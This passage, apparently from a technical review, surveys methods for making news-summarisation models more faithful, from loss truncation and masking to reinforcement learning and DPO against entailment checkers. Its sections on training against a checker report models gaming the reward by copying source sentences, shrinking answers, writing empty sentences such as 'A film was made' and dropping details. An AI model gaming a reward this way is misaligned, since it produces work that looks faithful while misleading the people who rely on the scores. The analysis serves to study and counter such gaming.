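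The masks were also imprecise. DAE found 84% of the unsupported words in a test set, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Goyal and Durrett used the same test set to choose the best version of DAE. A publisher with a different kind of summary would need new labels, because the version trained on XSum labels had a balanced accuracy of only 56% on CNN/DailyMail.

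Masking also doesn't teach the model to write "Lam". It only stops rewarding the model for writing "Jack", so the model has to learn "Lam" from other examples or from its earlier training.

### Truncating the loss

Loss truncation needs no labels or checker. Kang and Hashimoto noticed that Gigaword headlines with unsupported facts had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others. Among headlines with a loss above 40, more than 80% contained unsupported facts. A model can't easily predict what the article doesn't tell it, so a high loss is a sign of noise. Their method has three steps:

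1. Train on all the data for a while, so that the losses become informative.
2. Keep track of the losses of the last 10,000 examples, and find the level that separates the highest fraction $c$ from the rest.
3. Continue training, but skip any example above that level.

In the example with first names, a model that has finished step 1 adds a name 30% of the time. The loss on this decision is $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ for a reference with a name and $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ for one without. With $c = 0.3$, training skips exactly the references with names. None of the remaining references adds a name, so the loss falls as $q$ approaches zero. If $c$ were 0.2, 10 of every 80 remaining references would still have names, and the model would end up adding a name 12.5% of the time.

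The method seems likely to backfire when most references are noisy. If 77% of them added a name that wasn't in the article, the loss would be 0.26 for adding one and 1.47 for leaving it out. Training would skip the faithful references because their loss is higher, and the model would learn to add a name every time.

This calculation leaves out the choice of name. If the model considers ten names equally likely, each has a probability of 0.077, and a reference containing one has a loss of 2.56. That is higher than the 1.47 for a clean reference, so training skips the noisy references. Four equally likely names would be enough. Truncation can therefore still work on a very noisy dataset if the added details vary from article to article, as names and ages do, but it fails when they are easy to guess. A dataset as noisy as XSum also needs a large $c$. With 77% noise and $c = 0.3$, two thirds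 of the remaining references would still be noisy even if every skipped reference were noisy.

Kang and Hashimoto also offer a theoretical justification, based on how easily somebody could tell the model's texts from the references. The total variation distance, TV, is 0 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if an ideal judge could always tell them apart. They prove that

$$\text{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL} + 2c + c^2$$

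where KL is the amount by which the model's loss on the kept examples exceeds the lowest possible loss. Reducing the loss on the kept examples thus limits how far the model can be from the full set of references. But TV can't exceed 1, so the bound is empty once $c$ passes about 0.41. On Gigaword they used $c = 0.6$, and the case for that setting rests entirely on experiments. It also discards many good headlines, since only about 35% were noisy.

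In the main test, people rated how much of the information in a headline came from the article. The truncated model scored 3.79, ordinary training with beam search 3.51, and the human-written headlines 3.63. However, the truncated model also produced many candidate headlines, and the program chose one at random from the tenth with the lowest loss, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from truncation alone.

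On XSum, the method lowered the sentence error rate only slightly in Goyal and Durrett's comparison, and Goyal and colleagues found no improvement over ordinary training. They point out that a 20-word summary may have only three or four wrong words, which barely affect its average loss. When they skipped individual words instead of whole summaries, errors fell while ROUGE and abstractiveness stayed about the same. They trained normally for 5,000 steps and then ignored the half of the words with the highest losses. In the rugby reference, this removed "Jack", "Championship" and "2018".

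A high loss can also mean that a word is a good paraphrase. One football reference summary describes a goalkeeper as "partially successful" in challenging a ban, which the article supports in other words. Goyal and colleagues found that such words had high losses too. The loss alone can't separate paraphrase from invention, so ignoring high-loss words may remove both. For CNN/DailyMail, Goyal and colleagues wanted less copying, so they ignored the low-loss words instead.

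Truncation also treats true and false additions differently. Cao and Wang describe a BART summary of an article about a testimonial match for the footballer Wayne Rooney. The article supported neither his first name nor the opponent, Manchester City. BART gave the correct "Wayne" a probability of 0.92 and the start of the incorrect "Manchester City" 0.10. Truncation would therefore tend to leave well-known facts in the training data and remove obscure ones. This doesn't enforce a strict definition of faithfulness, though some editors might be happy with it.

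### Contrasting right and wrong summaries

Ordinary training shows a model only references, never a wrong summary to avoid. Cao and Wang added wrong summaries through contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent similar items alike and different items differently. One of their references concerns an emaciated owl found in Flintshire. They produced wrong versions in four ways:

- swapping in another name from the article, such as Bettisfield
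- deleting a name and having BART fill the gap without seeing the article, which put the owl in South Yorkshire
- having a summariser rewrite everything after a certain point, which put it in Nottinghamshire
- collecting a summariser's own outputs in which it had given a name or number a low probability

For a correct example besides the reference, they translated the reference into German and back. The training program then compares the model's internal representations of these texts. For the reference $r$, its paraphrase $p$ and the wrong versions $n$, the extra loss is

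$$-\ln\frac{e^{s(r,p)}}{e^{s(r,p)}+\sum_n e^{s(r,n)}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two representations. Suppose the paraphrase has a similarity of 0.9 to the reference and a single wrong version has 0.8. The extra loss is 0.64. If training lowers the wrong version's similarity to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.37. Cao and Wang added this to the ordinary loss, so the model still learned to write the reference.

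The fourth kind of wrong summary worked best on XSum. Judges compared the contrastive model's summaries of 100 articles with those from a model given ordinary training. On XSum, they found the contrastive model's summaries more factual in 31% of comparisons and less factual in 7%. On CNN/DailyMail, the figures were 20% and 2%. The rest were ties. On XSum, judges also rated the contrastive model's summaries less informative (13%) slightly more often than more informative (9%).

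Cao and Wang also tried unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of the words in a wrong summary. With BART, it scored lower on QuestEval than contrastive learning in 12 of 14 comparisons. That version penalised every word of the wrong summary, including the correct ones.

Contrastive learning treats every reference as correct, so it does not address reference noise. On XSum, it could train a model to treat "Jack Lam" as right and "Peter Lam" as wrong for an article that supports neither name.

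### Marking errors in model-written summaries

By 2025, language models wrote better news summaries than those in most datasets. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, therefore discarded the reference summaries and trained models on summaries written by language models. They still used the articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail, and the chat dialogues from SAMSum.

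Four open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters wrote the summaries. GPT-4o then read each one with its source, explained any problems and listed the unsupported spans, meaning the exact words at fault. Its prompt included two worked examples. In one, a summary of a collision between an airliner and a helicopter near Washington gives 76 deaths instead of 67 and describes an evasive manoeuvre by the jet that investigators had not established. The example marks only the words that contain these errors, not the whole sentences.

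This gave 111,897 training summaries, and GPT-4o found no errors in 64,219 of them. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had errors in 64% of its CNN/DailyMail summaries and 70% of its XSum ones. For the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 17% and 25%. When the 8B model's news summaries contained an error, GPT-4o marked only about a tenth of the text, so a method that penalised the whole summary would wrongly penalise the rest.

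Huang and colleagues' baseline was ordinary fine-tuning on only the summaries without marked errors, which is the old filtering method applied to better data. They compared it with three methods that also use the faulty summaries. Each method gives the faulty summaries a weight $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, and the others a weight of $1-\epsilon$.

*Gradient ascent* reverses the usual loss for the marked words. If the model gives a marked word the probability $p$, the loss for that word is $\epsilon\ln p$, which falls as the word becomes less likely. *Unlikelihood training* uses $-\epsilon\ln(1-p)$ instead. Both discourage the word, but they behave very differently once it is already unlikely:

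| Probability of the marked word | Gradient ascent, $\ln p$ | Unlikelihood, $-\ln(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.30 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.001 |

Under unlikelihood training, the model gains almost nothing by lowering the probability below 0.1, whereas gradient ascent keeps rewarding it for going lower, without limit. This probably explains why gradient ascent helped only with a weight of 0.01. With larger weights, the models eventually stopped writing coherent text. Unlikelihood training still worked with a weight of 0.7.

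*Task vector negation* works on the model's parameters after training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on good summaries and another on faulty ones, and recorded how the parameters of each had changed. They then added the first set of changes to the original model and subtracted the second:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} + (1-\epsilon)\,\tau_{\text{good}} - \epsilon\,\tau_{\text{faulty}}$$

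Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $\tau$ for the changes.

The main measure was G-Eval, for which GPT-4o rates consistency with the source on a scale of 1 to 5. These are the results for news:

| Articles | Model | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Llama 3.2 1B | 3.88 | 3.84 | 4.10 | 3.74 |
| XSum | SmolLM2 1.7B | 3.99 | 4.03 | 4.24 | 4.09 |
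| XSum | OLMo 2 7B | 4.38 | 4.42 | 4.60 | 4.55 |
| XSum | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.59 | 4.63 | 4.70 | 4.69 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Llama 3.2 1B | 4.14 | 4.17 | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| CNN/DailyMail | SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.29 | 4.31 | 4.46 | 4.44 |
| CNN/DailyMail | OLMo 2 7B | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.77 | 4.71 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.73 | 4.74 | 4.80 | 4.79 |

Unlikelihood training scored highest for every model on every dataset, with gains of 0.06 to 0.24 over the baseline. Task vector negation beat the baseline on the dialogues for the two larger models but lowered the 1B model's score on all three datasets. Model size mattered more than any of the methods. On XSum articles, the 1B model with unlikelihood training still scored well below the 7B model without it.

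This design is risky because GPT-4o both labelled the training data and graded the results. If it misses a certain kind of error, summaries with that error count as good examples, and G-Eval is likely to miss the error again. This could easily happen with true background details that aren't in the article, because language-model judges often accept them. If GPT-4o instead wrongly marks fair inferences as unsupported, training makes the model avoid them, and the grader scores the change as an improvement.

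As an invented but plausible example, suppose 25 of 100 summaries are unfaithful, and the annotator flags 20 of these but also 7 or 8 of the 75 faithful ones. About 7% of the unflagged summaries would then contain errors, which is tolerable. But more than a quarter of the flagged ones would be faithful, and the model would learn to avoid their correct wording. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish how reliable the labels are.

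Some evidence does not depend on GPT-4o. With unlikelihood training, AlignScore rose for all four models on both news datasets, for example from 0.906 to 0.919 for the 8B model on XSum articles. BARTScore, which measures how readily BART could reproduce the article from the summary, rose in seven of the eight cases. Huang and colleagues disregard BARTScore because it often fell for the other methods and on the dialogues, but on news it supports their preferred method. However, AlignScore can rise when a summary merely copies more of the article, and the study doesn't report how much the summaries copied or how much of the important content they covered. No human readers rated the summaries, so although the improvement is likely, its size is uncertain.

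It is also unclear how much marking individual words helped. The formula for task vector negation only needs summaries to be sorted into good and faulty, yet the method performed almost as well as unlikelihood training for the larger models. Huang and colleagues did not test this directly by comparing unlikelihood training on the marked words with unlikelihood training on whole summaries.

### Fine-tuning a large model on news

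The derivation of the 30% rate doesn't depend on a model's size. A larger model knows more first names, so more of its guesses will be right, but training on noisy references will still teach it to guess. A publisher that used each article's opening sentence as the summary of the rest would recreate XSum's problem. Leaving the opening sentence in the source article would avoid much of this problem, though the model might then learn to copy that sentence.

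Commissioned or model-written summaries are usually a better starting point. Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise articles from both standard datasets, and readers rated these summaries about as highly as those from the best GPT-3 model. Model-written summaries cost much less, and a large model can produce hundreds in a few hours, according to Xu and colleagues. These summaries still need checking, but modern checkers can assess whole claims, whereas the filters of 2021 mostly matched names.

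Loss truncation may now be most useful for choosing which training examples people should review. After training the model briefly, a developer can sort the examples by loss and give those with the highest loss to an editor, who can delete fabrications and keep good paraphrases.

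## Training a model against a checker

Besides cleaning the training data, a checker can score summaries that the model writes, and the model can learn to write more like the ones that score well. This training needs articles but no reference summaries, so reference noise can't affect it directly. The risk is that the model learns to raise its score without becoming more faithful.

### An entailment reward

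Reinforcement learning trains a model on a numerical reward for its output instead of on examples to imitate. Some earlier summarisation work based the reward on similarity to a reference summary, which brought the noise back in. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, compared the summary with the article instead. They fine-tuned T5 on XSum in the ordinary way and kept a frozen copy, called the anchor. The model then wrote summaries, an entailment checker scored them, and the training program made high-reward summaries more likely. The reward for a summary was

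$$(1-\alpha)\ln P(\text{entailed}) \;-\; \alpha\ln\frac{P_{\text{model}}(\text{summary})}{P_{\text{anchor}}(\text{summary})}$$

The first part of the reward rises with the checker's confidence that the article entails the summary. The second part penalizes the model for drifting away from the anchor. Without this penalty, a model could earn nearly the full reward with a faithful but almost useless summary, such as "There was a fire" for the article about the Leeds warehouse.

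The setting $\alpha$ controls how far the model will drift from the anchor for a given gain in entailment. Suppose the anchor nearly always writes "Harlow Foods is to cut 60 jobs", which the checker gives a probability of 0.2. Once in a thousand times, it writes "Harlow Foods may cut up to 60 jobs", which gets 0.9. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, always writing the second summary would raise the reward from −1.45 to −0.79, so the model would learn to switch. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, switching would lower the reward from −1.29 to −1.47, so the model would keep its false summary.

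Roit and colleagues tried both values. They also sampled summaries more randomly during training with the weak anchor, so $\alpha$ isn't the only difference between the two versions. These are the results for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters:

| Training | Passed by the checker | Supported, according to people | ROUGE-1 | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.9% | 27.3% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
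| Ordinary, on pairs the checker passed | 74.5% | 31.3% | 43.8 | 20.7 |
| Reward, strong anchor ($\alpha=0.2$) | 83.2% | 39.0% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Reward, weak anchor ($\alpha=0.1$) | 94.7% | 56.6% | 41.8 | 17.7 |

The same checker helped far more as a reward than as a filter on the training data. People judged only 100 articles, but the difference between 31% and 57% is too large to be chance. The weak-anchor summaries were shorter than the ordinary ones, but the judges found that they covered the important points more often (78% against 62%).

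The checker's pass rate is a poor measure of how many summaries are supported. With the weak anchor, it passed about 95% of summaries, while people rejected about 43%. If the 100 articles were typical, at least 38% of summaries must have passed despite being unsupported. The checker was lenient before training too, but by the end it could catch very few of the remaining errors, because the errors training removed were mostly ones it could detect. A publisher that trains a model against one checker should use a different one to check the model's summaries.

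Most of the remaining errors were small additions of names, numbers, places or job titles. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't mention his job. The checker had accepted most of these errors, possibly because it relied on its own knowledge, as language-model judges sometimes do.

Roit and colleagues also looked at 60 cases in which the checker's verdict on a summary changed during training with the strong anchor. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had chosen a vaguer description. One summary had said that two astronauts "landed in Florida" and now said that they "returned to Earth", which loses little. But another no longer mentioned that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter", only that they had been arrested, and an editor would probably want to restore the suspected offence.

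The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, shortened its summaries much more, to half the length of the references, while its entailment score went up.

### Learning from pairs

Using a score directly as a reward can be unstable. Ye and colleagues tried it in early experiments and found that models often lost existing abilities unless both the model and the checker were large. They switched to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only pairs of summaries of the same article, with a label marking the better one.

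Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as before, a high reward with little drift from a frozen reference model. (This is an earlier copy of the model, like Roit's anchor, and has nothing to do with reference summaries.) For any reward $r$, they show that the ideal model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

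where $x$ is the article, $y$ a summary, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model's probability and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty on drift. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible summary. But the equation can also give the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\ln Z(x)$$

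The last term depends only on the article, so it cancels when one summary's reward is subtracted from another's. If the probability that a judge prefers one summary depends on the difference in reward, through the logistic function $\sigma$, the loss for a preferred summary $y_w$ and a rejected summary $y_l$ is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

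The formula printed by Ye and colleagues lacks the minus sign and the reference model, presumably by mistake.

Training begins with the model the same as the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the preferred summary becomes twice as likely while the rejected one becomes half as likely, the loss falls to 0.41. It would fall by the same amount if the preferred summary became half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the two changes. DPO therefore teaches the model which of two summaries is better without guaranteeing that it will write the better one more often than before.

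People could supply the labels, but they reward other things besides faithfulness. On a dataset of Reddit posts, training on general human preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models that Ye and colleagues tested, by 11.8 points for BART. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) uses no labels. Its method, MPO, always ranks a summary written with beam search above one that the same model wrote by random sampling. Beam search is more faithful on average, but this rule will sometimes rank the worse summary higher.

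### Two checkers that have to agree

Ye and colleagues replaced MPO's fixed rule with two checkers. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes two summaries of an article that differ only slightly. The first is the best result of a beam search. The second is either the runner-up from the same search or the result of greedy decoding.
2. SummaC-Conv, which combines entailment scores for pairs of sentences, and SBERTScore both score the two summaries. SBERTScore measures how similar in meaning each summary sentence is to the closest article sentence, then averages the results.
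3. Each checker's scores become a simple preference for one summary. If the checkers disagree, the program discards the pair.
4. The model trains on the remaining pairs with DPO.

Suppose the two summaries are "Harlow Foods warned that up to 60 jobs could go" and "Harlow Foods said that 60 jobs will go". If SummaC gives them 0.70 and 0.15 and SBERTScore gives them 0.81 and 0.79, both score the first higher, so the program keeps the pair. The program ignores the size of each difference, so the two scales don't have to be comparable, but a lead of 0.02 counts as much as a lead of 0.55.

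Ye and colleagues chose the decoding methods by measuring the AlignScore of each model's XSum summaries before training:

| Model | Beam search, best | Beam search, runner-up | Greedy | Random sampling, two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 19.2, 18.4 |
| GPT-J | 59.7 | 58.3 | 50.5 | 17.4, 17.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 86.1 | 85.3 | 83.6 | 67.3, 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 82.5 | 82.4 | 80.5 | 60.2, 59.6 |

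Sampling did much worse for every model, and BART and GPT-J lost more than 40 points. Greedy decoding was only slightly worse than beam search, except with GPT-J. The gap between the two beam-search results was at most 1.4 points, so the runner-up must often have been more faithful, which is a problem for MPO. Training BART with MPO on pairs from beam search and greedy decoding lowered its score from 61.9 to 36.3.

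DPO also works well with pairs of similar summaries. If two summaries begin with the same words, the model gives those words the same probability in both, so they cancel out of the loss and training concentrates on where the summaries diverge. With Ye and colleagues' labels, BART reached 86.6 when both summaries in each pair came from beam search, but 72.0 when one came from random sampling.

Requiring both checkers to agree should make the labels more accurate. If each checker picked the better summary 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 49% of pairs and both wrong on 9%. The program would keep those 58% of pairs, and 84% of them would be labelled correctly. In practice, the checkers disagreed on 29% to 37% of the XSum pairs, and discarding these improved the result in seven of eight comparisons. The largest gain was for BART, from 78.5 to 86.6.

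The improvements on XSum varied a lot between models:

| Model | AlignScore before | After MPO | After Ye and colleagues' method | FactCC before and after | ChatGPT preferred the newly trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4 billion parameters) | 61.9 | 62.0 | 86.6 | 65.7, 83.3 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 | 53.5 | 75.8 | 62.4, 80.6 | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 79.8 | 88.7 | 75.1, 77.4 | 42.0% |
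| DeepSeek-R1 (7 billion) | 82.5 | 81.3 | 83.2 | 75.9, 80.5 | 39.0% |

BART and GPT-J had already been fine-tuned on XSum's noisy references, while the other two models had only been prompted. Much of the older models' large gain may therefore come from undoing the effects of that fine-tuning. For a publisher that prompts a current model, the gains of 2.6 and 0.7 points are more relevant. Ye and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek improved least because it writes out its reasoning before it summarises, and the checkers assessed only the final summary.

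The last column shows which summaries GPT-4o mini preferred when it compared the old and new ones for 500 articles. No people rated any of the summaries. GPT-4o mini judged overall quality and preferred the old summaries for three of the four models, mainly because they contained more detail. Its prompt told it to choose the more faithful summary only if both were bad, so its preference doesn't contradict the AlignScore results. But it suggests that the models had learned to leave things out, as Roit's did.

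The AlignScore gains may also be misleading, because SummaC-Conv, SBERTScore and AlignScore all compare summary sentences with parts of the article, and a sentence copied from the article usually scores highly on all three. This shared bias toward copying can't be removed by requiring SummaC and SBERTScore to agree, or detected by using AlignScore for the final test. Ye and colleagues don't report how much their trained models copied.

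### How much of the gain is copying?

*FEQA* (2020) had already found that factual errors became more frequent as models wrote more abstractive sentences, which reword the source instead of copying it. A method could therefore improve faithfulness just by making a model copy more.

Researchers usually measure copying with two numbers introduced in the paper on the Newsroom dataset. Coverage is the share of the summary's words that belong to fragments copied from the article, including single words. Density gives more weight to long fragments:

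$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_f |f| \qquad \text{density} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_f |f|^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of words in the summary and $|f|$ is the number of words in a copied fragment. A ten-word summary with copied fragments of six and two words has a coverage of 0.8 and a density of 4. If those eight words came one at a time from different places, coverage would still be 0.8, but density would drop to 0.8.

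Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) used coverage in *Faithful or Extractive?* to test whether earlier methods did more than increase copying. They divided the Gigaword headlines into four groups by coverage and trained a BART model on each, with no attempt to improve faithfulness. Three people judged each model's headlines for 200 articles. The results show how faithful a headline tends to be at a given level of copying, so a better method should produce more faithful headlines at the same level. The last column below is a straight-line estimate between the neighbouring groups.

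| Training | Coverage | Faithful | Expected from copying alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most abstractive quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Most extractive quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| All headlines | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Masking unsupported words | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |

Loss truncation and masking both beat ordinary training by 3 to 4 points on all the headlines, but neither beat a model that copied as much. The differences from the scores expected for that amount of copying are too small to show that the methods were worse than copying. Masking did beat the expected score on a second dataset, of how-to articles, but there is no sign that either method taught BART to reword news headlines more accurately.

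Headlines can be made more faithful without copying more from the article. When Ladhak and colleagues used human judgments to pick the best of four models' headlines for each article, 98% of the chosen headlines were faithful, with a coverage of only 64%. An automatic selector based on FactCC did less well, but 84.2% of its headlines were faithful at a coverage of 64.6%, compared with the 82% or so that copying alone would predict.

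By these measures, Roit's model doesn't seem to have relied on copying. Its coverage rose from 69% to 75%, but some increase is inevitable when a model stops adding names that aren't in the article. Density stayed below 1, so there were hardly any long copied passages. The model had learned from XSum to reword heavily, and the anchor kept it close to that style. A model that already copies a lot can more easily raise its score by copying more.

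### When copying becomes the strategy

In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in question answering rather than news summaries. Their models wrote answers of up to about a hundred words from passages found by a search system. The reward was a familiar one, the share of sentences that a version of MiniCheck classified as supported.

Suppose an answer has $n$ sentences, of which the model copied a share $\rho$ and wrote the rest itself. Let $s_c$ be the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts and $s_a$ the share of newly written ones. The checker then accepts $\rho n s_c$ copied sentences and $(1-\rho)ns_a$ new ones. Dividing the total by $n$ gives

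$$\text{reward} = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a)$$

If the checker accepts 80% of new sentences and 98% of copied ones, the model can raise its reward by copying more. When the share of copied sentences, $\rho$, goes from 0.39 to 0.73, the reward rises from $0.80 + 0.39 \times 0.18 = 0.87$ to $0.80 + 0.73 \times 0.18 = 0.93$, even though the new sentences are no more reliable than before.

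The gap between $s_c$ and $s_a$ reflects a real difference in faithfulness. In human-labelled answers from RAGTruth, 12.2% of newly written sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. But using the checker's score as a reward encourages the model to copy sentences instead of writing new ones.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. The table shows the results on ASQA, a standard set of questions. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

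| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Correct facts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with an anchor | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |
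| DPO, pairs that copy equally | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

With plain GRPO, the reward was nearly perfect, but the answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and contained far fewer of the facts the question asked for. Four in five answers had no newly written sentences.

Copying can't explain the whole rise in reward. Before training, the checker accepted about 96% of the copied sentences in this model's sampled answers, so copying everything at that rate would give a reward of about 96, not 98.9. The model must also have become choosier about what it copied or wrote, and a 14-word answer leaves little room for error. (The table counts copied words, whereas $\rho$ counts copied sentences, so the worked example matches it only roughly.)

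The usual remedies caused other problems. An anchor like the one Roit and colleagues used kept copying at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote more empty sentences. A penalty for copying made the model decline most questions. Llama 3.1 8B, trained with plain GRPO, earned a reward of 99.8 without copying. It came to write sentences such as "A film was made", and its answers contained 0.5% of the correct facts.

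The two DPO rows are the most relevant to Ye and colleagues' method. Training on the checker's preferences raised copying from 39% to 45% even when the two answers in each pair had almost the same amount of copying. The near-identical summaries in Ye and colleagues' method probably limit this effect too, but there's no reason to assume they remove it.

### Paying only for new sentences

GRPO gives every word of an answer the same credit. For example, a model might produce two answers of three sentences each. The checker accepts all three sentences in the first answer, although one is copied, and two of the three in the second, which the model wrote entirely itself. The rewards are 1 and 0.67, so GRPO makes every sentence in the first answer more likely, including the copied one, and every sentence in the second less likely, including the two good ones. Huang and colleagues avoided a similar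 problem by penalising only the words that GPT-4o had marked as unsupported.

Pham and colleagues give credit to individual sentences. A sentence earns credit only if it passes three tests:

- fewer than half of its words belong to runs of five or more words copied from the passages
- the checker does not accept it from the question alone
- the checker accepts it from the passages

Credit grows with the checker's confidence, from 0 at the cut-off to 1 when it is certain. The program then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of sampled answers. In the example, if the four good new sentences earn full credit, they become more likely, whichever answer they came from, and the copied and unsupported sentences become less likely.

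Pham and colleagues trained four models this way and tested each on five sets of questions. The error rate of newly written sentences fell in all 20 cases, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported new sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. The models copied less and refused less often. For Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, answers grew from 73 words to 81, and the share of correct facts stayed at about 45%.

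A different model from the one used in training judged the errors, and people confirmed the improvement for Llama 3.1 8B only. They found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before. In 75 direct comparisons with the untrained model's answers, they preferred the new answer 22 times and the old one 12 times, with the rest tied. Ratings from two language-model judges showed no overall difference in quality between the trained and untrained models, while the other methods did worse.

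The tests seem to matter more than scoring by sentence, since a version that scored each sentence but left out the first two tests copied more than the untrained model in every case. Because refusing earns no reward under the new method, models sometimes answered when the passages didn't contain the answer, which would matter in a question-answering service.

### When a news summary should copy

News summaries usually need some exact wording. The Leeds article says that police "are questioning" a man, and a model that keeps those words can't misreport him as a suspect under arrest. Criminal charges, official figures and quotations also need exact wording. Pham and colleagues accept that an ordinary faithfulness reward already works where people want verbatim quotation.

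*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, using DPO to train models to prefer answers built largely from the source's own words. Its main motivation is medical information. In one test, the model answers questions about passages that contradict what it learned in training. After training on only 365 examples, Llama 3 8B answered 92.8% of these questions in line with the passage, compared with 80.2% for the best rival method, which used 18,000 examples. This test doesn't use news either, but a model that follows the source over what it learned in training would be useful when an article names a new president or prime minister.

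Copying does more harm when a sentence depends on its surroundings. "The company said up to 60 jobs could be at risk" is word for word from the article, and a checker would pass it, but on its own it doesn't tell the reader which company. Copying also takes more words than rewriting. The Leeds article's three sentences have 36 words, and an XSum reference averages 23. "Four people went to hospital after a Leeds warehouse fire; police are questioning a man, and up to 60 jobs could go" has 22 and keeps the main point of each sentence. A copied summary of that length would have to leave out at least one of the three sentences, and its consistency score wouldn't depend on which one.

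Pham and colleagues' rule against copying would need changes before a newsroom could use it. Under this rule, the summary sentence "Police are questioning a 34-year-old man after a fire at a Harlow Foods warehouse in Leeds" would count as copied and receive no reward, because every word belongs to a run of at least five words from the article. But the model has joined two sentences, which is what an abstractive summariser is meant to do. The word "after" also suggests a link that the article doesn't make, so even a sentence made entirely of copied fragments can be unfaithful.

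For news, a better rule might exempt quotations and penalise only whole sentences copied from the article, while a checker still examined any new link between copied fragments. The method would also gain less on one-sentence summaries, like XSum's, because they have no other sentences to separate. Until someone tests such a rule on news, a publisher that trains a model against a checker should at least compare the summaries' coverage, density and length before and after training. If the consistency score has risen but the summaries have become much shorter or more extractive, people need to read a sample before the publisher treats the change as an improvement.

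## Steering, choosing and correcting summaries without retraining

A publisher that uses a commercial model usually can't change the model's parameters. It can still change the model's input, generate several summaries and keep the best, or correct a summary afterwards.

### Putting the facts first

The easiest method is a longer prompt. In *NewsLensAI*, Maheshwari, Taploo and KhudaBukhsh used a program to pick out the people, organisations, places and dates in 1,500 news articles. Llama 3 then summarised each article twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a list of these "Important Entities" added.

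With the list, entity overlap rose from 93.1% to 98.7%, and Maheshwari and colleagues report about 60% fewer hallucinated entities. They don't define overlap. If it is the share of names in the summary that also appear in the article, unsupported names fell from 6.9% to 1.3%, a drop of about 80%, so the 60% figure must measure something else. Their main evidence of better factual consistency is a rise in BERTScore, which can't detect hallucinations, and they didn't have people rate the summaries.

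A list of names can only prevent errors in names. It might stop a model from placing the Leeds fire in Bradford, but not from inventing an arrest.

In *NTS-CoT*, Lyu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ask the model about events as well as names. Their system builds timelines from many articles on one topic. In a preliminary check, volunteers found unfaithful content in 28.6% of single-article summaries and missing information in 23.7% of summaries that combined several articles. The new method makes the model answer five questions about each article before summarising it: what happened, who was involved, where, when and with what result. The summary prompt then contains both the article and the answers. If the answers include "Police are questioning a man", the model should be less likely to write "arrested". But if an answer is wrong, the summary will probably repeat the mistake.

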